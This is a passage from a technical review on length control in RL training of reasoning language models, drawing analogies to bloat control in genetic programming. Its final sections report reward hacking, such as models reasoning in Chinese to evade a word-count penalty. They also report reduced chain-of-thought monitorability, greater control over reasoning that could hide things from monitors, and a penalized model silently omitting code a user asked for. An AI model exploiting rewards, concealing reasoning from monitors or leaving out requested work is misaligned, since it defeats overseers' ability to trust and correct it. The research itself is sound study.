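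*DAPO* (2025), in which ByteDance and Tsinghua University introduced the GRPO variant that Chang and colleagues used, objects that this penalizes good reasoning for its length alone. It describes two alternatives. Overlong filtering removes truncated responses from the training loss. Soft overlong punishment adds a penalty that rises as a response approaches the limit:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \ell \le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}} \\[1mm] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-\ell}{L_{\text{cache}}} & \text{if } L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}} < \ell \le L_{\max} \\[2mm] -1 & \text{if } \ell > L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

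Here $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length and $L_{\text{cache}}$ is the width of the zone in which the penalty rises. In the experiments, the zone began at 16,384 tokens and generation stopped at 20,480. Before the length penalty, a right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a right answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the zone, scored 0.5. A right answer at the end of the zone scored 0, still more than a short wrong answer.

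The table gives the scores of a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 as *DAPO* added one technique after another.

| Configuration | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + overlong filtering | 36 |
| + more room for rare tokens to gain probability | 38 |
| + soft overlong punishment | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token in the loss | 42 |
| + leaving out tied groups | 50 |

Filtering appears to add six points, but only compared with plain GRPO, which punishes truncated responses by default. The comparison doesn't show what filtering adds once the soft punishment is in place. In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, kalomaze reports that, according to the documentation of verl, the software library used for the experiments, most of the runs, including the best one, left out filtering because it overlapped with the soft punishment.

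### The treatments applied to four responses

The next table compares the treatments on the group of four, with a limit of 700 tokens that truncates only the longest response. Each entry is the initial change in average length under GRPO, in tokens per unit of $\eta$, counting the truncated response at the 800 tokens it would have reached. Entries for culling are averaged over the random draws. The rising penalty starts at 500 tokens, reaches its maximum at 900, and uses *DAPO*'s rewards of 1 and −1.

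| Control | Two right, two wrong | All right | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +100 | 0 | 0 |
| Culling at a rate of 0.3 | +53 | −66 | 0 |
| Limit, zero reward | −58 | −173 | 0 |
| Limit, filtered but counted in the group mean | −14 | −43 | 0 |
| Limit, filtered and left out of the group mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rising penalty | +41 | −204 | −204 |

Giving the truncated response zero reward lowers the covariance of reward and length in the original group from 0.5 to −0.25, or to −0.19 if we count that response as 700 tokens long. The only right answer left is 400 tokens long, below the average of 500, so the average length falls.

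Filtering removes both the reward the long response would have received for a right answer and the penalty it would have received for being cut off. When the group mean also excludes that response, the average length doesn't change at first. The change in the first column is exactly zero only because the right answer's length happens to be midway between those of the two wrong ones.

Culling and truncation have no effect when every answer is wrong, because a wrong answer already gets the worst reward. In this respect, both work like a correctness gate. The rising penalty also applies to wrong answers, and GRPO's normalization magnifies it in tied groups, as it does a linear penalty. *DAPO* avoids this by excluding tied groups.

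Normalization doesn't cancel the effect of the culling rate, because the rate determines how often culling happens. At a rate of 0.03, the average length in the group where every answer is right falls by 7 tokens instead of 66. A fixed coefficient has no such effect in a tied group.

The closest pairing in the table is therefore an absolute limit with zero fitness and truncation with zero reward. Tarpeian culling is a looser match for truncation because it removes only a random share of the candidates above its threshold, while truncation cuts off every response that reaches the limit. The culling threshold also moves with the average, so half the candidates may be at risk however short they become, whereas a token limit has no effect once responses fit within it.

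Culling saves the compute needed to evaluate a program that already exists, while truncation saves the compute needed to generate tokens past the limit. Checking a language model's answer usually takes far less compute than writing it, so culling a finished response would save almost nothing.

Saving tokens during training doesn't necessarily teach the model to write less. *ESPO* (2026) describes a version of PPO that stops a response during generation when a running measure of regret meets a set condition. The experiment let some responses finish and only simulated the stop. These full responses were about as long as those from ordinary PPO, although the stopped ones were much shorter. The simulation also measures the share of correct answers that the rule would have cut off, which would help in choosing a fixed limit too.

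### Whether filtering fills the group with long responses

Replacing an oversized child with its parent gives the parent an extra place in the next generation, whereas a filtered response gets no such benefit. Both rules still protect long candidates from being penalized for exceeding the limit.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) splits the average reward on a prompt into two factors, $P\,m$, where $P$ is the probability that a response finishes within the limit and $m$ is the average reward of responses that finish. This split can be used to see how much protection filtering gives. Training can raise the product by making the model finish more often or by making its finished answers better. If we ignore GRPO's division by the standard deviation and assume a large group, the three treatments weight these goals differently. Here $\nabla$ is the change in parameters that raises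 a quantity fastest.

| Treatment of truncated responses | Direction of the update |
|---|---|
| Zero reward | $P\,\nabla m + m\,\nabla P$ |
| Filtered but counted in the group mean | $P\,\nabla m + (1-P)\,m\,\nabla P$ |
| Filtered and left out of the group mean | $P\,\nabla m$ |

A zero reward for truncated responses gives the model an incentive to finish within the length limit. That incentive disappears when the group mean leaves out truncated responses. Including them in the mean restores some of the incentive, but less as truncation becomes rare.

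Suppose a model uses two styles of reasoning equally often. The brief style always finishes and is right 60 percent of the time. The long style finishes half the time and is right in 80 percent of those cases, so it is right 40 percent of the time overall. Giving truncated responses zero reward gives the brief style an advantage of 0.2 over the long one. Filtering them instead favours the long style, by 0.05 if they still count in the mean reward and by 0.13 if they don't.

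The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* found the same order when training a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model with 16 responses per problem and a limit of about 8,000 tokens. When truncated responses were left out of the group mean, finished answers became more accurate, but the share of truncated responses rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell. The report calls this a form of reward hacking, in which the model improves its score without doing what the trainer wanted. Filtering that kept truncated responses in the mean gave results between those of filtering that left them out and those of no filtering.

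All three models were equally accurate on AIME 2024 with a limit of 32,000 tokens at test time. The model trained without filtering used its tokens more efficiently, so the final Skywork recipe has no filter.

In a later experiment, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026, *EasyPPO*) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 200 programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. They used PPO, in which a second network's predictions replace the group mean. When they filtered truncated responses out of the training of both networks, the reward of finished responses improved while the share of truncated ones approached 100 percent. They explained this by deriving that, in the ideal case, this filtering maximizes reward among finished responses only, as in the last row of the table. The exact result holds for whole responses but not necessarily token by token.

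Filtering truncated responses from the language model's update alone worked better. The second network still learned from them, so its predictions included the penalty for not finishing. This version reached the highest reward of the three, though truncation still spiked near step 160.

The run with no filtering collapsed repeatedly, so giving truncated responses their ordinary reward isn't always safe either, at least under PPO. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the instability to noisy rewards in the training of PPO's second network, which GRPO doesn't have. That may be why the unfiltered Skywork run went well, but the two studies also differ in task and model.

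Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, wanted to make programming responses longer, and filtering truncated responses out of the loss helped. Filtering more of them made response length grow faster and end closer to the maximum, though filtering 30 percent produced growth about as fast as filtering them all. With complete filtering, performance rose quickly and then dropped.

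Their own method filters out a truncated response only if it isn't repetitive, and then only with a set probability. This is nearly the reverse of the Tarpeian method, because it spares a random share of the long candidates instead of penalizing a random share. The method was more stable than filtering all truncated responses or none, and it reached a higher final score.

Three studies with different algorithms and tasks found that responses grew toward the length limit or past it. This is enough evidence to say that filtering out truncated responses can lengthen responses, as parent copying lengthens programs. The effect should be small when truncation is rare, because there is little to filter.

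Frequent truncation can also stall training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of failures in reinforcement learning, describes a run in which many good responses reached the limit. Filtering discarded most of the batch and left too few responses in each group to compare, so the reward stopped improving. The loss didn't reveal the cause, and the solution was to raise the limit.

kalomaze makes the general case against exclusion: "Masking does not induce pressure." A user of the finished model sees every response, including the ones that run too long, so training should count them as well. Hard problems tend to need long responses, so excluding these may also make the model worse at hard problems.

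kalomaze cites Open-R1, an open project in which reward rose while test scores fell, as a possible example. The project's developers had called filtering essential for stability and later reported that larger batches solved the problem. kalomaze doubts that explanation but concedes that too many things varied to prove filtering was responsible.

Kalomaze also complains that *DAPO* computes the group mean before it removes truncated responses, so the mean includes responses that the update then ignores. This is inconsistent, but it controls length better than removing them first would, because the truncated responses at least lower the mean and so give the others some credit for finishing. The main objection holds up well, and a trainer who wants shorter responses shouldn't expect filtering to produce them.

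### Training on the shortest responses

Some methods exclude long responses from training to shorten the model's output. Shrivastava and colleagues sample a larger group of responses than usual and train on only the shortest few. They compute advantages from the rewards of the responses they keep and set the advantage of the rest to zero.

This is overlong filtering with a limit that depends on the group. Keeping the three shortest of the four example responses has the same effect as the 700-token limit with the truncated response left out of the mean. If only the two shortest remain, average length initially grows by 50 tokens per unit of $\eta$, half the rate without control. Rejecting the 800-token response removes its credit but does not make it less likely than before.

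The table gives averages over five benchmarks for Phi-4-reasoning. The third column is the share of GRPO's growth in length that each version avoided.

| Responses used | Mean tokens | Growth avoided | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9,500 | – | 69.2 |
| All 8 (GRPO) | 13,000 | 0% | 72.1 |
| Shortest 6 of 8 | 12,900 | 5% | 72.7 |
| Shortest 8 of 16 | 12,000 | 30% | 73.4 |
| Shortest 4 of 16 | 11,500 | 44% | 72.0 |
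| Shortest 8 of 24 | 11,100 | 54% | 71.7 |
| Shortest 4 of 24 | 11,000 | 58% | 72.3 |
| 8 of 16 with the most reward per token | 10,200 | 80% | 71.7 |

None of the differences in accuracy from GRPO was statistically significant. The share of responses kept mattered most, but keeping less than about a quarter to a third brought little further gain. Every version still wrote longer responses than the model did before training, as one would expect from a rule that takes credit away from long responses without discouraging them.

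The version in the last row also discourages long wrong answers. Wrong answers in these runs could receive negative rewards, and dividing a negative reward by a larger length brings it closer to zero. A long wrong answer therefore ranks above a short wrong one, is more likely to stay in the group, and then gets a strongly negative advantage. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute this version's larger savings to that direct pressure.

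They also kept more responses for harder problems, from 4 of 16 on the easiest quarter to 8 of 16 on the hardest half. This avoided 46 percent of the growth in length, compared with 36 percent when they kept 6 of 16 for every problem.

Tarpeian culling saves computation that can go into more search, whereas the shortest-response method uses extra computation to sample two or three times as many responses so that the model learns to be brief. Shrivastava and colleagues argue that the extra sampling is worthwhile because training happens once and the finished model saves tokens every time someone uses it.

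### A cutoff relative to the group

A method from language-model training comes closer to Tarpeian culling because its cutoff follows the current average. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, call it Dynamic Outlier Truncation. It acts only when every response to a problem is correct. It cuts any response longer than

$$T = \mu + \alpha\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of length in the group and $\alpha$ is normally 3. It leaves a response alone unless the cut would remove at least 32 tokens. The checker then scores the shortened text again, and a response that has lost its final answer becomes a wrong one.

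They developed the method after finding that responses grew longer even on problems the model already solved every time. When every response in a group is correct, GRPO gives each one zero advantage, so the growth must have come from training on other problems. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often begin a new stretch of reasoning, became more common on both easy and hard problems.

The cutoff affected fewer than 0.5 percent of responses, yet average length fell steadily. GRPO's normalization helps explain how so few cuts could have this effect. If the cutoff causes one of 32 right answers to be scored as wrong, that answer gets an advantage of −5.6, while the other 31 each get +0.18. The method depends on large groups, because in a group of $n$, no response can be more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations above the mean length. With $\alpha = 3$, the cutoff can therefore never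 act on a group of ten or fewer.

Wu and colleagues also set a maximum of about 8,000 tokens during training, so their results are a partial test of Luke and Panait's finding about combined controls. During testing, responses could run to 32,768 tokens. The table gives accuracy followed by mean tokens for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Version | AIME 2024 | AMC (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
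| Before training | 30.0 / 15,498 | 64.1 / 10,316 |
| Fixed limit alone | 51.5 / 6,879 | 81.3 / 4,851 |
| Fixed limit and outlier cutoff | 52.2 / 5,151 | 80.6 / 3,140 |
| The same, without the all-correct restriction | 47.8 / 5,071 | 79.7 / 3,014 |

Adding the cutoff to the fixed limit saved another 25 percent of tokens on AIME 2024 and 35 percent on AMC, with almost no change in accuracy. This is consistent with the result from genetic programming, but the comparison has no run with the cutoff alone, so it can't show that using both works better than using either one alone.

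The last row shows that leaving harder problems alone helps, since dropping that restriction lowered the AIME 2024 score by more than four points and saved hardly any tokens. The cutoff also has to stay far from the mean, because training collapsed when $\alpha$ was 1 or 2. Tarpeian culling can safely put its threshold right at the mean because it spares most of the programs above it, whereas a cutoff that applies to every response beyond it has to be set where fewer responses exceed it.

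### The case for plain truncation

*DLER* argues that a fixed length limit, with zero reward for responses that exceed it, is enough without other length controls. It attributes the poor results of earlier studies to the training algorithm used with the limit.

The limit in its experiments was 4,000 tokens, far below the 13,241 that the 7-billion-parameter model initially averaged on AIME 2024. Early in training, nearly half of all problems had no rewarded response among 16, mostly because every response was too long. Those problems provided no training signal, so the model learned only from problems it could already solve briefly. Tightening the limit from 16,000 to 4,000 tokens also made the advantages noisier, raising their variance from 0.29 to 0.40.

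*DLER* makes three changes to GRPO. It divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group, gives rare tokens more room to gain probability, and replaces groups whose responses all earn the same reward with new problems. With plain GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as responses got shorter. With batch normalization alone, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps. With all three changes, responses shortened quickly, then grew to use more of the 4,000-token limit.

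The resulting 7-billion-parameter model averaged 2,405 tokens over five benchmarks, down from 7,747, and scored at least as well as before on all of them. On AIME 2024 it went from 55.4 to 55.6. Li, Lou and colleagues, who used the standard GRPO advantage, found a loss of 8.5 points with the same limit. The difference fits the argument that the algorithm caused the loss.

An outside test by Wu and colleagues was less favourable. The larger released *DLER* model scored 50.6 on AIME 2024 and 33.6 on AIME 2025, compared with 55.1 and 39.9 for the model it started from. It roughly matched that model on AMC and MATH-500, which are easier. The 1.5-billion-parameter version improved on all four benchmarks. Wu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, but they tested both models the same way, with a procedure close to *DLER*'s. The 4,000-token limit therefore probably reduced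 the larger model's ability on the hardest problems, even with the better algorithm.

*DLER* also tried other length terms with the same three changes, including the reward from L1-Max. These balanced accuracy and length differently, but none clearly improved on truncation. Training with truncation took less compute because generation stopped at the limit, while L1-Max needed complete responses. Because the L1-Max run had no hard limit, the experiment compares truncation with the alternatives but doesn't test them together.

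One extension lowers the limit from 4,000 tokens to 2,000 only on problems that the model solves more than half the time. This shortened the larger model's responses by another 10 percent, but its AIME 2024 score fell from 55.6 to 53.9.

Some evidence suggests that giving truncated responses zero reward does more than limit length. In the analysis of *Cliff* (2026), a method that gives credit for the part of a response before its first mistake, training was stable only when overlong responses were counted as entirely wrong. The method tolerates growing responses more than GRPO does, so it presumably has a greater need for a firm limit.

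A tight limit can also be temporary. In the first stage of Skywork's training, about 40 percent of responses exceeded the limit of about 8,000 tokens. For the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose mainly because more responses finished, while the accuracy of finished responses fell sharply. After that, their accuracy began to rise too. By the end of the stage, the average length of responses to AIME 2024 problems had fallen from 12,500 tokens to 5,400, with similar accuracy when the test allowed 32,000 tokens.

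The trainers then raised the limit, and both length and accuracy started to rise. In a separate comparison, a run that began with a limit of 8,000 tokens and moved to 16,000 matched the final accuracy of one that had 16,000 from the start, and saved about 100 hours of training over 1,000 steps.

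## What is lost when programs or responses are shortened

When Skywork's trainers raised their token limit, accuracy rose along with length, so the tight limit had presumably been holding back some useful reasoning. The case for applying bloat controls to language models depends on such losses being small. It has three premises:

- Most of the extra length is inactive.
- Removing it leaves behaviour unchanged.
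- Shorter solutions generalize better, meaning that they do better on cases outside the training data.

If removing code leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, the shorter program makes the same errors on new data as the longer one. Shrinking a program can therefore improve generalization only by changing what the program does. Likewise, if an answer doesn't depend on some filler, deleting the filler saves tokens but can't correct the answer.

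### Inactive code in programs

An editing routine can find some inactive code by simple algebra, such as the subtree multiplied by zero in `(+ 4 (* 0 (+ x 9)))`. It can also replace a subtree with a constant and run the program on the training cases. If no output changes, the subtree made no difference on those cases, but this does not prove that it is inactive on all inputs. Suppose a program uses one formula when x is above 100 and another otherwise. If the training data stop at 80, the formula for large x looks inactive, but deleting it would make the output wrong at x = 150.

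Deleting provably inactive code is safe once a run has finished, but deleting it during the run affects what evolves next. Soule, Foster and Dickinson found that programs kept growing after such deletions by adding code that the deletion routine didn't catch. Deletion can also make a population converge early. Crossover takes subtrees from inactive code as well as active code, and the inactive subtrees may be useful in another program. Removing them leaves less variety to recombine.

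Fitness can keep improving while programs grow, as it did in William Langdon's very long runs. The improvement was slow enough that it could easily be missed over a few dozen generations, and a strict size limit might have prevented it.

### Program size and errors on new data

The best theoretical support for small programs is a bound in *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming*. It applies to every program with at most $s$ nodes and a depth of at most $D$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected error $L$ on new data satisfies

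$$L \le \hat L + \frac{C_1RG\sqrt{s}}{\sqrt m} + \frac{C_2B\sqrt{\log N}}{\sqrt m} + \frac{C_3\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt m}$$

where $\hat L$ is the error on $m$ training examples and $N$ is the number of tree structures that the limits allow. $R$ limits the size of the constants in a program, $G$ limits how strongly its predictions respond to changes in them, and $B$ limits the predictions themselves. $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are fixed numbers.

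The term with $G$ is the penalty for fitting constants, and the term with $B$ is the penalty for choosing among structures. The logarithm of the number of structures grows roughly in proportion to $s$, so both terms grow with the square root of $s/m$. Allowing programs four times as large doubles both terms, and using four times as much data halves them.

The bound depends on the maximum program size the search allows, not the size of the program it finds. A 10-node program from a search that allowed 1,000 nodes has the same guarantee as a 1,000-node program from that search. The bound therefore supports hard size limits more directly than it supports parsimony pressure.

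Counting the possible programs gives little support to the usual depth limit of 17. For operators with at most two arguments, a depth limit of $D$ affects how fast the number of tree structures grows with size through the factor $4\cos^2(\pi/(D+2))$. This factor is 3.89 at a depth of 17 and approaches 4 as the limit is raised. With four operators, three fixed leaf symbols and adjustable constants, the limit of 17 lowers the logarithm of the number of programs, per node, by less than 1 percent. A tree of that depth can still have more than 100,000 nodes.

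A smaller size limit can also raise the bound on error on new data. If it cuts the bound's size-dependent terms from 0.2 to 0.1 but raises the training error by 0.15, the bound rises by 0.05.

In *Tarpeian Bloat Control and Generalization Accuracy*, Mahler, Robilliard and Fonlupt (2005) tested whether culling with the Tarpeian method improves generalization in symbolic regression by favouring simpler programs. It helped on some problems and hurt on others, and they concluded that it isn't safe to use blindly.

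This link between size and overfitting has no direct counterpart for responses. Symbolic regression produces a program that people apply to new data, whereas a response answers one prompt. In language-model training, the model has to generalize, and it has the same number of parameters whether it writes 500 tokens or 5,000. Any claim that shorter responses are better therefore needs other evidence.

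### Tokens as steps of computation

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, and later tokens can build on the results of earlier ones. Writing the response is therefore part of solving the problem, so deleting even repetitive text might change the answer.

Arora and Zanette analyse a simplified case in which a length reward does not reduce accuracy. They treat the model as a table that can assign any probability to any response, separately for each prompt, and assume that every prompt has at least one correct response. Training can then move all the probability to the shortest correct response. But a network has to compute its response instead of looking it up. The shortest correct response to a competition problem may be a single number, which the network might be unable to find without writing out the steps.

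Redundant reasoning is hard to measure directly, but one indication is how far responses can shrink before accuracy falls. Li and colleagues' multiplicative method used 58 percent fewer tokens than standard GRPO on MATH500 and scored slightly higher. Evidently, much of the length of the standard GRPO responses was unnecessary.

Responses that are already short can be cut less before accuracy suffers. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports 50 steps of GRPO on Llama-3.2-1B with a penalty of 0.005 per token. The last column below gives the fall in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy.

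| Benchmark | Mean tokens | Accuracy (%) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard (GSM8K with larger numbers) | 97 → 40 | 15.3 → 8.1 | 47% |
| GSM8K | 78 → 29 | 53.9 → 35.6 | 34% |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 40 → 17 | 64.3 → 54.3 | 16% |
| MultiArith (simple arithmetic) | 41 → 18 | 97.8 → 83.9 | 14% |

Responses shrank by about 60 percent on every benchmark, but the share of correct answers lost was larger on the harder benchmarks. Some of the difference may come from earlier training on data that overlapped with the two easiest benchmarks.

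On GSM8K, the length penalty subtracted 0.39 from the reward for a 78-token response and 0.15 for a 29-token one. Shorter responses therefore raised the average reward after the penalty from 0.15 to 0.21, even though accuracy fell by 18 points.

### Losses on hard problems

Penalizing length only when responses are correct should keep a model from giving up correct answers for shorter ones, but it doesn't fully protect hard problems. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on science questions with a length penalty that applied only when all eight responses in a group were correct. Responses up to the median length kept their full reward. Above the median, the penalty rose steadily with length, and the longest response lost its whole reward.

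The table gives accuracy in percent. In a separate test on science questions, the median length of the model's reasoning fell from 681 tokens to 230 over the 200 steps.

| Training with the penalty | GPQA-Diamond (science) | MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 78.6 | 77.9 |
| 100 steps | 46.5 | 76.7 | 60.8 |
| 200 steps | 44.3 | 75.5 | 58.8 |

Accuracy on AIME fell by 19 points, which is more than the slight effect on performance that Anwar and colleagues describe. Their description is fair for MMLU-Pro. The penalty applied only to groups in which every answer was correct, so the model must have learned to be brief on problems it solved every time and carried this over to problems it often failed. The change of subject from science to mathematics is an unlikely cause of the drop, because training the original model on the same science questions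 with a different objective left its AIME accuracy the same or slightly higher.

Anwar and colleagues took a model that had been trained for 100 steps with a length penalty and applied an objective that rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's output, with no reward for correct answers. AIME accuracy recovered from 60.8 to as much as 71.7 percent. Some of the reasoning that the penalty had removed was probably helping the model find the answer.

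Wu and colleagues also restricted their outlier cutoff to groups in which every answer was correct, yet they lost almost no accuracy. Their cutoff affected fewer than 0.5 percent of responses, while a penalty that starts at the median affects up to half of the responses in an all-correct group. The strength of the length pressure seems to matter, as well as the restriction to all-correct groups.

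### Short answers and easy questions

Short responses are often more accurate than long ones, but this may only be because easier questions get shorter responses. Suppose a model answers an easy question in about 500 tokens and is right 90 percent of the time, and answers a hard one in about 5,000 tokens and is right 30 percent of the time. The short responses are right three times as often, even if length has no effect on accuracy for either question.

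Nohara and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Su and colleagues that compared one model's responses to the same question. Very short and very long responses were both less likely to be correct, so differences in question difficulty don't fully explain the link between length and accuracy. However, a response may also be long because the model got stuck. Nohara and colleagues also cite Ghosal and colleagues, who found that making a fixed model reason for longer can lower its accuracy. This is better evidence that extra reasoning can itself reduce accuracy.

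Nohara and colleagues' results suggest why very short and very long responses both do badly. They measured the share of sampled answers that differed from the most frequent answer to the same problem. In three of the four cases they examined closely, this share was lowest at an intermediate length. Models with very short responses did not consistently favor one answer, while those with very long responses often gave answers other than the most frequent one, which was usually right. A length control can therefore make answers more consistent, but it can make them less consistent if it shortens responses too much.

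### Consistency and faithfulness

Inconsistent answers also make a model's reasoning a worse guide to its behaviour. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is its chain of thought (CoT), which researchers call faithful if it reflects how the model reaches its decisions. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examines how length controls affect faithfulness.

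Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B were each trained on competition mathematics with three length controls: truncation at a fixed limit, L1's token budget in the prompt, and Kimi k1.5's group-normalized length term. The L1 models were tested with budgets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which brought the total to 15 cases.

Their measure of faithfulness uses a second model as a predictor. The predictor sees a question and the trained model's answer, then guesses how the model will answer a similar question. If its accuracy is $a_{\text{no}}$ without the model's reasoning and $a_{\text{cot}}$ with it, the score is

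$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}}-a_{\text{no}}}{1-a_{\text{no}}}$$

For example, if the reasoning raises the predictor's accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, it has achieved 30 percent of the possible improvement.

The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 cases. For Olmo3-7B, L1 training shortened the reasoning by about 70 percent and lowered the score from 38.4 to around 21 percent. But the Kimi term shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65 percent and raised its score from 29.8 to 33.1 percent. Truncation shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 42 percent and Olmo3-7B's by 29 percent without lowering either model's score.

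In most of the cases where faithfulness fell, over half of the loss came from less consistent answers. If a model gives the same answer only 60 percent of the time, nobody can predict its answer more than 60 percent of the time. Across the 15 cases, the change in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency and only 0.46 with the change in length.

In a test on diabetes records, the original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1 percent of the others. In its reasoning, it named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a budget of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes in 91 percent of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose. It still emphasized glucose in its reasoning, but its answers no longer reliably followed that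 reasoning.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared the trained models with the originals, so some of the inconsistency may come from reinforcement learning on mathematics rather than from length control.

### Two definitions of admitting a hint

Another test of faithfulness adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches its answer to A, faithful reasoning should give the hint as a reason. Arora and Zanette counted reasoning as faithful if it contained keywords such as "Stanford" or "professor", and reported that their length penalty lowered faithfulness by this measure.

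A two-week experiment on Qwen3-4B found the opposite using essentially the same penalty. The two researchers trained the model on 2,400 of Arora and Zanette's mathematics problems, then tested it on 5,000 questions with hints. A language model judged whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. By this standard, faithfulness rose as responses got shorter, and it also rose in two other models.

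Much of the disagreement comes from how faithfulness is defined. Reasoning that mentions the professor and states that the professor's opinion will be ignored, but still ends with the professor's answer, passes the keyword test and fails the stricter one. When the two researchers applied the stricter test to Arora and Zanette's own models, faithfulness also rose with the penalty. With a keyword test, they got results close to the original ones, although the position of the hint in the prompt also made a large difference.

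About 59 percent of Qwen3-4B's increase in faithfulness remained after adjusting for length, so a shift toward lengths at which the original model was already more faithful can't explain all of it. The researchers found no convincing explanation for the rest. The test covers only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, so it can't detect a model that cites hints as the reason for answers it would have given anyway.

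### Shortcuts and refusals

In the same experiment, the penalized Qwen3-4B took more shortcuts. One task was to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens, which had a single error. The original model was right in 94 percent of 100 attempts, usually by checking every word. The penalized model was right in 84 percent, and in half of its failures it judged whole paragraphs at a time and found no mistakes. Asking it to work step by step restored the word-by-word check, so the penalty had changed which method the model chose, but the model could still use the old one.

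In another set of tasks, models had to turn a method into a separate function and output the complete revised code. On two of these tasks, the most heavily penalized model often stopped before copying the methods that came after the one it had moved, none of which needed changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need a change, performance recovered completely.

The omitted methods only partly fit the idea of inactive length. Copying them required no problem-solving, but a user who asked for complete code still needed them. A judge that read the model's reasoning couldn't detect the decision to leave them out.

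The researchers also gave the models 2,500 requests involving fraud and deception. In all three models, the penalty made curt refusals more common and refusals with an explanation less common. The overall refusal rate changed little.

### Shorter reasoning and human oversight

Shortening a program usually makes it easier to understand. The shortened program is still the complete mechanism, and anyone can run it and trace it node by node. A language model's response is only a partial record of the computation inside the network. Developers read responses, or have another model read them, to look for deception and other unwanted behaviour. A length penalty can remove the parts they need, and genetic programming has no close counterpart to this loss.

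Monitorability is how well a reader can detect such behaviour from the reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that longer reasoning tends to be more monitorable. This doesn't establish how much a length penalty would lower monitorability, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested on the same 15 cases.

In one test, the prompt or a tool's output revealed a user's views, and a monitor had to tell from the reasoning whether those views had influenced the answer. The monitor's score, which also counts false alarms, fell by at most 0.08 when the reasoning was shortened by up to 70 percent. Even very short reasoning often began by summarizing the user's views.

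The other test added a misleading sentence to a medical question, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. Scores fell by 0.1 or less for most of the trained models, but by more than 0.2 for all three with L1's 512-token budget. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Among Qwen3-8B responses that gave the suggested answer, the share whose reasoning ignored the misleading sentence, as judged by the monitor, rose from 6 to 40 percent. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the colleagues' opinion but presented it as confirmation of its own clinical argument.

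The amount of compression predicted the loss better than the final length did. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token budget wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B trained with truncation, but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. A minimum length that works for one model may therefore be too short for another.

Anwar and colleagues measured a broader loss of information in GPT-OSS-120B. A language model rated whether the reasoning contained every step needed for the answer and whether a person could follow it. After 200 training steps with the length penalty, the combined score, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA-Diamond, from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME and from 3.96 to 3.87 on MMLU-Pro.

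The objective that they used to repair the damage compares the reasoning in a group. If $z_i$ is the reasoning in response $i$ to prompt $x$, and $o_i$ is the output that follows it, the reward is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i\mid x,z_i) - \log\left(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n \pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model, $n$ is the number of responses and $|o_i|$ is the length of the output. The reward is high when the output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the other responses' reasoning. It is zero when all the reasoning makes the output equally likely. That can happen because the reasoning is idle, but also because every response works its way to the same output, so a low value doesn't prove that the tokens are inactive.

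Anwar and colleagues report that this training recovered 56 percent of the loss on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 80 percent of the token savings. In their detailed results, however, the repaired model scores 3.465, slightly below the compressed model's 3.480, so the size of the recovery is uncertain.

The length penalty also made the model better at obeying restrictions on what its reasoning could contain. It followed such instructions 3.2 percent of the time before training and 9.1 percent after 200 steps. Shorter reasoning has fewer chances to break a rule, but the rate after training was still 6.1 percent when adjusted for length. A model with more control over its reasoning could presumably hide more from a monitor.

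OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) treats this kind of control and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning as two warning signs. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control, while better pretraining and some architecture changes improve unwritten reasoning. It expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. If Anwar and colleagues' result holds for other models, length penalties would add to that trend.

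Models can also take advantage of how a penalty measures length. Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe a 2025 study by MacDermott and colleagues in which a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability, but the models learned to exploit the reward by reasoning in Chinese. This probably worked because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a counter that splits text at spaces would count a long passage as a few words.
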